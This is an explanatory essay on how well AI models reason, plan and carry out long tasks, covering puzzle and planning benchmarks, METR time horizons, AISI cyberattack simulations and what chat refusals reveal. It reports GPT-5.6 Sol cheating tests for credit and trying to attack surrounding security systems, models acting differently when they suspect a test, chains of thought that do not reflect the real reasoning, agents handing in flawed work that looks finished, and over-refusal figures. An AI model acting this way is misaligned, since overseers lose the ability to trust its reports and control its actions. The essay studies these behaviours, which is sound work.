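In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called Apple's results "wrong" and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He also said that it would be interesting to revisit the results, which suggests that he knew of no published rerun. The essay gives no data to support his claim, and Bubeck promotes OpenAI's reasoning models to scientists.

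Models differ in how long a task they can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps of a running sum a model could carry out in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed 2,176.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) independently tested newer models on a different task from Apple's, with mixed results. The task uses randomly generated hidden rules that turn a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. Each rule is a list of terms. A term checks three of 12 positions and equals 1 only if all three are 1, and switches in the row determine which terms are active. The result is 1 if an odd number of the active terms equal 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 example rows with their results, and must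 identify the next term from 220 possibilities.

The model must work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel it. With 255 known terms, about half of them active in any row, this takes about 4,000 small checks, none of them difficult. The rules are random, so the answer can't be in the training data.

Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol found the next term in all ten attempts when it had 15 known terms, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in six of ten. With 127 known terms, each model succeeded in three of 100 attempts. With 255, Sol succeeded in one of 100 attempts and Opus in none. When both models could write and run code, Opus succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts on the longest sequences, and Sol succeeded in 44 of the 46 attempts that a server error didn't interrupt.

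The models benefited more from running the code than from having it in the text. In a further test on smaller models, Koplow and colleagues left a working program in the text but stopped the models from running it, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Apple saw a similar result when it supplied the algorithm.

Models newer than GPT-5.5 do collapse on a long exact computation without tools, though Bubeck may still be right about Apple's particular puzzles. Models are also improving fast on some hard puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, solved none of 200 very hard Sudokus in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50. It hit its 100,000-token limit on 14 of the 23 it didn't solve, so part of the old dispute about output limits applies to this test too.

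### Planning with the words disguised

Subbarao Kambhampati, the Arizona State University computer scientist mentioned earlier, had been testing language models on planning for years before Apple's paper. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, gives a model a starting position, a goal, and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the structure of Blocks World but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, so that "pick up" might become "attack". This doesn't affect a program that works with the structure, but a model that relies on having read many examples about blocks should do much worse.

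Early models failed almost completely on the disguised version. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that Kambhampati was perhaps the first to show that a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, had the kind of problem Apple later described.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them disguised. Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97%. The smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied widely between sets.

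PlanBench is now too easy to separate the best models, since its Blocks World problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) therefore tested models on 360 new, much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program verified every plan. The disguised version replaced all names with random strings. The paper compared the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the field's 2023 competition.

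| System | Solved with familiar words (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's performance depended entirely on familiar words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly depended on them at all. GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan, which had 1,729 steps. These results show that some language models can plan, at least where someone has written down every possible action and its effects. A language model may still not be a sensible tool for the job, since the conventional planner typically needs only a single processor and a few seconds.

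Recognising familiar problems can't account for most of Gemini's success when random strings replaced the familiar words. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised four of the eight types of problem from their structure, and it may have drawn on similar examples from training. But on the four types it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random strings, compared with 141 with familiar words. On the other four, the total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97.

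### Right answers by the wrong route

A high score can also come from a method that the test's designers didn't intend. Suppose the rule in a visual puzzle is to keep only the largest shape, and the largest shape is red in every example. A solver that learned to keep the red shape would get full marks until someone changed the colours. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models doing well on a carefully designed set of visual analogy puzzles by using what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The models' accuracy therefore overstated how often they had identified the intended rules.

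Experiments described in Quanta cast doubt on whether a model's chain of thought reveals which method it used. In 2025, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. A model that the lab trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote an invalid one before a correct answer.

In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots give a network more positions at which to compute, but they can't record an intermediate result, such as the coin's position in the earlier cups example. They therefore don't allow the longer sequence of operations that written steps make possible. The experiment shows that some gains from a chain of thought don't depend on its words, but not that the words never matter.

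A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, gave mathematics questions to leading reasoning models with public weights. Between 30% and 60% of the steps in their chains of thought had minimal causal effect on the answer, so 40% to 70% had more than a minimal effect. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. People working through a problem on paper also write lines they don't end up needing.

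This weakens the safeguard of having a supervisor read an agent's chain of thought to find out why it chose an action, because the text may have had no part in the choice. The agent may still have made inferences, since the studies of Claude's internal activity described earlier found intermediate steps that never appeared in the text.

### Kambhampati's hypothesis

Kambhampati explains both the successes and the odd chains of thought by what he calls "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a reasoning model has absorbed a vast number of worked solutions. Its chain of thought adds text to its input that makes a suitable solution more likely to come next, rather than carrying out the steps of an argument, much as a person might mumble half-remembered words to jog their memory. The text can help even if it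 is false or meaningless.

The hypothesis also explains the collapse on long puzzles. A model that has learned what solutions look like, but not the procedure that generates them, should fail at some point beyond the lengths it was trained on. Kambhampati calls this limit the inference horizon and accepts that newer models have extended it.

Several kinds of result would count against his view. If a model works from remembered examples, disguising the words in a problem should make it fail more often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 245 problems that way. Such a model should also do better on problems that resemble published ones. Sol got ten out of ten right on randomly generated rules, which is hard to explain by recall of examples, though it failed on longer rules, as he would expect. A more decisive test would train a model only on short problems and check whether it solves much longer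 ones without tools. Even then, a model with the right procedure could fail because of the noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe.

The word "approximate" is vague. If combining known techniques into a proof that nobody had written counts as retrieval, then so does much of what mathematicians do, and the hypothesis no longer predicts that a model will fail at any particular problem. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified how different from the training data a problem has to be before retrieval stops working.

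### The results of 2026

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody had published a solution for the model to retrieve. Bubeck told Quanta that the model worked without the proof checker Lean. OpenAI released a summary of the model's chain of thought, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to study how the model arrived at the proof.

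Quanta treats the problem as solved, and Kambhampati spoke of "wondrous times" when asked about it, but the essay names no outside mathematician who checked the proof. Koplow and colleagues call OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, only a "claimed" solution. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, uses Lean to check its proofs.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes can't account for a rise this large, but they make the early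 score less certain. The benchmark grades final answers, so a high score doesn't mean anyone has checked the reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of acting in an unfamiliar place. Its tasks are turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a top model score of 0.50% when it released the benchmark in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software around the model), which allows a fair comparison between companies. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input.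 A change of harness can therefore make as much difference as several months of progress.

Given these results, it is unsafe to treat any particular failure as a lasting limit. The results from Apple's puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 were both accurate for the models tested, but the ARC-AGI-3 results were out of date within six months.

### Where nobody can check the answer

Nearly all of these successes come from tasks with answers that a program or an expert can check. Kambhampati thinks models do well on these tasks because developers can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, reward a model for being right, and give it a great deal of practice. They can't do this as easily for deciding whether to evacuate a town, because experts may disagree about the right choice even years later. We can't infer how well a model would make such a decision from its high scores in mathematics or its failures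 at the Tower of Hanoi.

Occasional success is also more useful when someone can check the answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives results for 100 questions from a workshop. Given 20 attempts at each, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 of them, but only 15% of its 2,000 attempts were correct. By September, newer models needed only one attempt per question to score much higher, with GPT-6 Astra answering 91 correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answering 85. A researcher who can recognise a valid proof can run a model like Opus 4.7 many times and discard the failures, but an operator who must decide now whether to cut power to a district gets one answer and cannot check it before acting.

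Planning tests also leave out the difficulty of working with incomplete or wrong information. Every problem Corrêa and colleagues set includes a complete and accurate list of what each action does. Someone who runs a water network or a hospital has no such list, and has to notice when a gauge is faulty or a colleague has already closed the valve.

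## How well models carry out long tasks

Fixing a fault in a large program may take an engineer a day. Each repair can expose another problem, and the next step depends on what has already failed, so nobody can list every action and its effects beforehand. METR, whose researcher Lawrence Chan objected to judging models without their tools, tests agents on software jobs of this kind. It reports the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

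### From human hours to a model's score

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity on each task. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

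METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h · 4^(−1/b).

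The two horizons can be far apart. In December 2025, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a shallow curve, with b at about 0.58. The curve predicts that the model would complete about 43% of tasks that take a person eight hours, so a user who accepts that success rate could give it a full day's work. Reaching 80% would require keeping to tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

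Extrapolating the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a time horizon of about seven seconds, but this is not a measured result. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times start without any background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

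A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. METR examined GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps with some failures but not others.

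### The latest values

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an unofficial summary, took the following values from METR's data file on October 6, 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
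| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3 hours 6 minutes (1.6–6.7 hours) |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The intervals overlap too much to show which model is more dependable, but the models' order at 50% does not reliably predict their order at 80%.

The 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is also nearly double the 27 minutes first reported, although the model had not changed. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January and corrected a mistake in the curve fitting in March. It reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as models complete more of the tasks.

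Mythos Preview is at the limit of what this suite can measure. METR reported the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long.

Cheating has made some results unreliable. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often got credit for tasks by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Metavert gives the model's 50% horizon as about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

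Two outside analyses give reason to trust the trend more than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for models than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

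The time horizon now doubles about every four months, and METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. If a model's 50% horizon is six times its 80% horizon and both keep doubling at that rate, then in about ten months models will succeed 80% of the time at tasks of the length they now complete half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works for METR, says she predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

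### Work that no program can grade

Nearly all of METR's original tasks had answers that a program could check. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

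The designs are improving, however. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

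TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes a typical failure in which an agent hands in work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. This is worse than an obvious failure because people who rely on the agent have to check everything to find which results to redo.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of fast AI forecasts, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task can be before models' success rate falls below 80%. His estimate is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's results overstate the length of real tasks that models can handle by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

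Some of that gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times newcomers, and according to Naam, an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as two hours might take 12 minutes inside a company. Unclear instructions and results that are hard to check could plausibly explain the remaining factor of three or four. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program score it.

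*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of capabilities.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The long tasks most relevant to harm are those in which an agent breaks into computer systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. A model that is good at individual techniques can still fail because it also has to make progress across many computers and keep track of what it has found.

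AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI had directed the models to attack and given them access to the network, so the result is evidence of what they can do, but not of whether they would start an attack on their own.

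In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference.

AISI also tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure didn't show that it couldn't attack industrial equipment. About a month later, AISI reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI notes that a later version of an existing model can bring a notable jump in capability.

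The test networks are easier to attack than most important real ones because they have no defenders watching for intruders and lack common defensive software. Models also aren't penalized for steps that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the tests can't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

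Models are much more reliable on separate parts of an attack. AISI gives them shorter exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest, which take an expert more than eight hours each, on every attempt. Its failures on the full networks therefore seem to come more from combining many techniques than from any single one, and the compounding of errors discussed earlier would matter most there. More computing also helps. Success on The Last Ones was still rising at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so the published rates are not the highest the models could reach.

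### Office software, a shop and a robot

Most jobs involve less coding than METR's tasks and more clicking, waiting and dealing with other people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to areas such as computer use and self-driving. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

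OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models do ordinary computer work. When it launched in June 2026, the best model fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. This score gives no credit for nearly finished tasks, which is appropriate when a partly finished task is useless or harmful, such as a payment made to the right person for the wrong amount.

In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but there are many of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 in money and goods on average, well ahead of the $844 that a human participant made, but its worst run finished below $500. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot what they had ordered, or fell into long loops of irrelevant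 messages from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's input filling up, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain them.

The same company's Butter-Bench, also from 2025, had language models direct a small wheeled robot through household errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Models struggled most with planning multi-stage routes and with social cues, such as waiting for someone to confirm that they had taken the delivery. Companies have since replaced the models used in both tests, and newer ones may do much better. But the vending machine test shows that a model can average well and still have a disastrous run, so a higher average doesn't by itself remove that risk.

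### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Unreliability hinders an operator who needs every job to succeed more than an attacker who can retry and needs only one success. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts and a p^n chance of completing all of n jobs. The newer Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones was p = 0.6. At that rate, an attacker has a 94% chance of at least one success in three attempts, while an operator has a 22% chance that three jobs all succeed.

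Real attempts are not fully independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so repeating those would achieve nothing. Such consistent failures protect a particular target better than they protect the public, because an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can try another.

Defenders can also make failure expensive. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of being noticed, and that the attacker loses access for good when it is. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

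p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the attacker succeeds about 81% of the time when defenders notice one failure in ten, and about 46% of the time when they notice half. If they notice none, as in AISI's simulations, an attacker that keeps trying always succeeds eventually. Detection can therefore matter as much as the model's skill, and an unreliable agent is most dangerous on the networks with the weakest monitoring.

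The more jobs an operator gives an agent, the more reliable the agent must be on each one to avoid a failure. To have a 90% chance of completing a year of daily jobs without a failure, an agent would need a 99.97% chance of succeeding at each job. METR publishes no time horizons for success rates close to that, and regulators require even higher reliability from some safety equipment.

Some developers have begun to report how consistently their models succeed over repeated attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five independent attempts. An operator could rely on the model for those questions, but would need to know in advance which ones they are.

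Checking each of an agent's results before using it, as a researcher can with a proof, helps an operator less when checking takes as long as doing the job or when the agent has to act immediately. An agent that adjusted a pump once an hour would make 8,760 decisions a year, and would get about nine of them wrong even if it were right 99.9% of the time.

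## What a refusal in chat reveals

The results on long tasks come from models set up to perform as well as possible. Most people use language models in a chat window, where the models usually refuse to help with a cyberattack. Whether a refusal indicates inability depends on its cause, which is rarely clear from the wording.

### Four sources of the same reply

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of declined requests and rewarding it for declining similar ones. The tendency to refuse is in the weights, so it is present wherever the model runs, though it can be stronger for some wordings than others.

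The company that runs a chat service also puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on one model, reports how the model responded to harmful requests in seven languages with and without these instructions. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of its responses were harmless. With the one from Anthropic's chat site, 99.53% were. The share of harmful responses fell by a factor of about 11 with no change to the model's weights.

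A filter is a separate program that reads a conversation and can stop it. Fable 5.1 has a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. A detector examines the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A second language model then reads the flagged conversations and uses the detector's result to help decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Any refusal or poor answer the user then gets comes from Opus 4.8 and is evidence about that model.

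Finally, the same model can reply differently to the same request depending on the user's account. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers looser limits after checking who they are. OpenAI's help page describes a setting in its coding app that turns on "reduced refusals" for these users and is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds stricter rules for users whom the company believes to be under 18.

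The wording of a refusal doesn't help much in telling these cases apart. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol responds to a request for software that gets around a password safeguard with a sentence that begins "I can't provide", whether OpenAI's filters are on or off. A version of Sol that OpenAI had retrained to refuse less answered the request, so "can't" in these replies means something closer to "won't".

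### Inability, over-caution and suspicion of a test

Sometimes a model declines because it can't do the task. When it lacks a tool or recognises that a question is beyond its abilities, it may respond in much the same words it uses to refuse a dangerous request.

A model may also refuse something harmless that it could easily have done, which developers call over-refusal. In Anthropic's tests of sensitive but acceptable requests, Fable 5.1 refused none without a system prompt and 0.34% with the chat site's prompt. For Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, the figures were 0.59% and 1.54%. The same kind of instructions that made harmful answers rarer also made needless refusals slightly more common. These figures leave out the filters, which cause further mistakes. Anthropic says it set Fable 5.1's cyber filter with a wide margin and expects it to block some harmless work. OpenAI warns that Astra's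 safeguards may interrupt jobs that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

The third possibility is that the model behaves differently because it has detected a test. The ability to detect tests is called evaluation awareness. According to the trade publication Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of Astra's samples when it reasoned at length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 models, reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and that the model didn't always mention it in its text.

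Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested in Mythos 5.1 with a tool that describes a network's internal activity in ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, the model supported a lonely user over many months and handled the situation well. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a test, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise. In other cases, the model complied even though the descriptions indicated that it thought it was in a fake environment built to test whether it would refuse.

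A model that suspects a test might therefore refuse because it expects an examiner to be watching, or help because it believes nothing real is at stake. Anthropic drew these cases mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often. The 41.1% figure is also limited, because it counts signs of awareness whether or not that awareness changed what Astra did.

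The boundary between refusing and helping can be unclear because a single reply may do both. Anthropic describes a reply that opened by declining to name a drug dose, which on its own would count as a refusal, and then gave specific details about how to inject more safely. Its graders counted many such replies as failures because of the detail, even when the text discouraged drug use.

### How far a refusal moves the odds

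Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't help with some dangerous task. They ask, and it refuses. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(refusal | capable) / P(refusal | incapable).

Suppose that capable models refuse such requests 95% of the time and incapable ones 90% of the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds that a model is capable by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the odds were even before the refusal, the probability that the model is capable rises from 50% to about 51%.

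The probability has risen because capable models refuse slightly more often in this example. Their developers may work harder on refusals. If the two rates were swapped, the probability would fall to about 49%. Even if incapable models refused every time and capable models refused 90% of the time, the ratio would be 0.90 and the probability would fall only to about 47%. The better developers are at training capable models to refuse, the less a refusal can count against capability.

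Asking again adds little evidence because the refusals aren't independent. They all come from the same training and the same filter. If they were independent, ten refusals would raise the probability to 63%.

The same rule gives a very different answer for a harmless request that nobody has trained the model to decline. A refusal is then good evidence of inability. Suppose someone asks a model to translate a letter into a little-known language, and that capable models decline 5% of the time while incapable ones decline 60% of the time. One refusal lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 8%.

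A refusal in chat is also good evidence about behaviour. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a strict one that refuses 95% of dangerous requests or a lax one that refuses 20%. After one refusal, the probability that it is strict rises to 83%, and after a second, on a separate request, to 96%. Someone who asks a dozen dangerous questions in a chat window and is refused each time has learned a good deal about how the model responds to such questions in chat.

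The 95% and 90% rates are invented, but OpenAI has measured and published how often its models respond to requests for advanced hacking work instead of refusing.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, retrained from Sol | 95.0% |

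Removing the filters made almost no difference, which suggests that Sol's own training accounts for nearly all of the refusals on this set. A filter has little left to catch when the model has already declined. Retraining accounts for nearly all of the jump from 2% to 95%. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some hacking tasks, but the difference in skill is much too small to explain a jump that large. Although Sol turned down 98% of the requests in this test, it did better than the retrained model at finding and reporting software flaws, and it did best of the group on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, under the standard limits.

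That contrast also shows how much the setting matters, since Sol did write attacks when a benchmark presented them as tasks. OpenAI also gave Sol the hardest tasks from an exploit-writing test, with its cyber safeguards off, to see whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs, while Astra never did. These were not ordinary working conditions, since the instructions asked for exploits, but nobody had asked for an attack on those systems. A model's refusals of users' requests are weak evidence about the steps it will take on its own as an agent.

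Experiments can test whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use by giving a model the same request in both settings, and some also look for a refusal signal inside the network. Clearly, not all agents refuse. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, a conference paper that proposes criteria for when an agent should refuse hacking work, reports that six of the eight leading models tested never refused to identify weaknesses in real systems. Defenders look for the same weaknesses to repair them, so a developer might disagree with those criteria, but nobody could infer from how these models behave in chat that they would refuse such work.

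### One model, two products

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold its most capable model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has filters that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has the same weights with some of those safeguards relaxed, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

In the tests of the 5.1 version that Anthropic published in September, the unfiltered model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. It took full control of the program under attack in 222 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The Firefox test left out the sandbox that normally contains such an attack, so the model would have had to do more to attack a real browser.

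Anthropic gives no such results for Fable 5.1. Its filter consistently caught the cyber tests and passed them to Opus 4.8, so Fable's scores would have been nearly identical to the older model's. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the same arrangement at the launch of Fable 5 and reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. A member of the public who tested Fable on hacking might conclude from the weak results that the model is weak, even though Opus 4.8 would have written the replies, not the model that produced the Firefox attacks.

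OpenAI similarly separates public and restricted use of Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the version released in September would review and repair code but wouldn't create sample attacks to prove that a flaw is real. With the looser Daybreak access, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws made public between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI notes that these results don't describe the model's default configuration.

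Both companies ran these tests themselves and benefit from a reputation for having powerful models. But they also had reasons to report lower scores, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of what it found. The comparison doesn't depend on the exact scores, because changing a customer's permissions is enough to turn a refusal into help without giving the model any new skill.

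### Testing without refusals

The European code of practice described earlier asks developers to correct for refusals in capability tests. One way is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones.

Some of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons measure whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. Anthropic found that these tests were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", and took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only version. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

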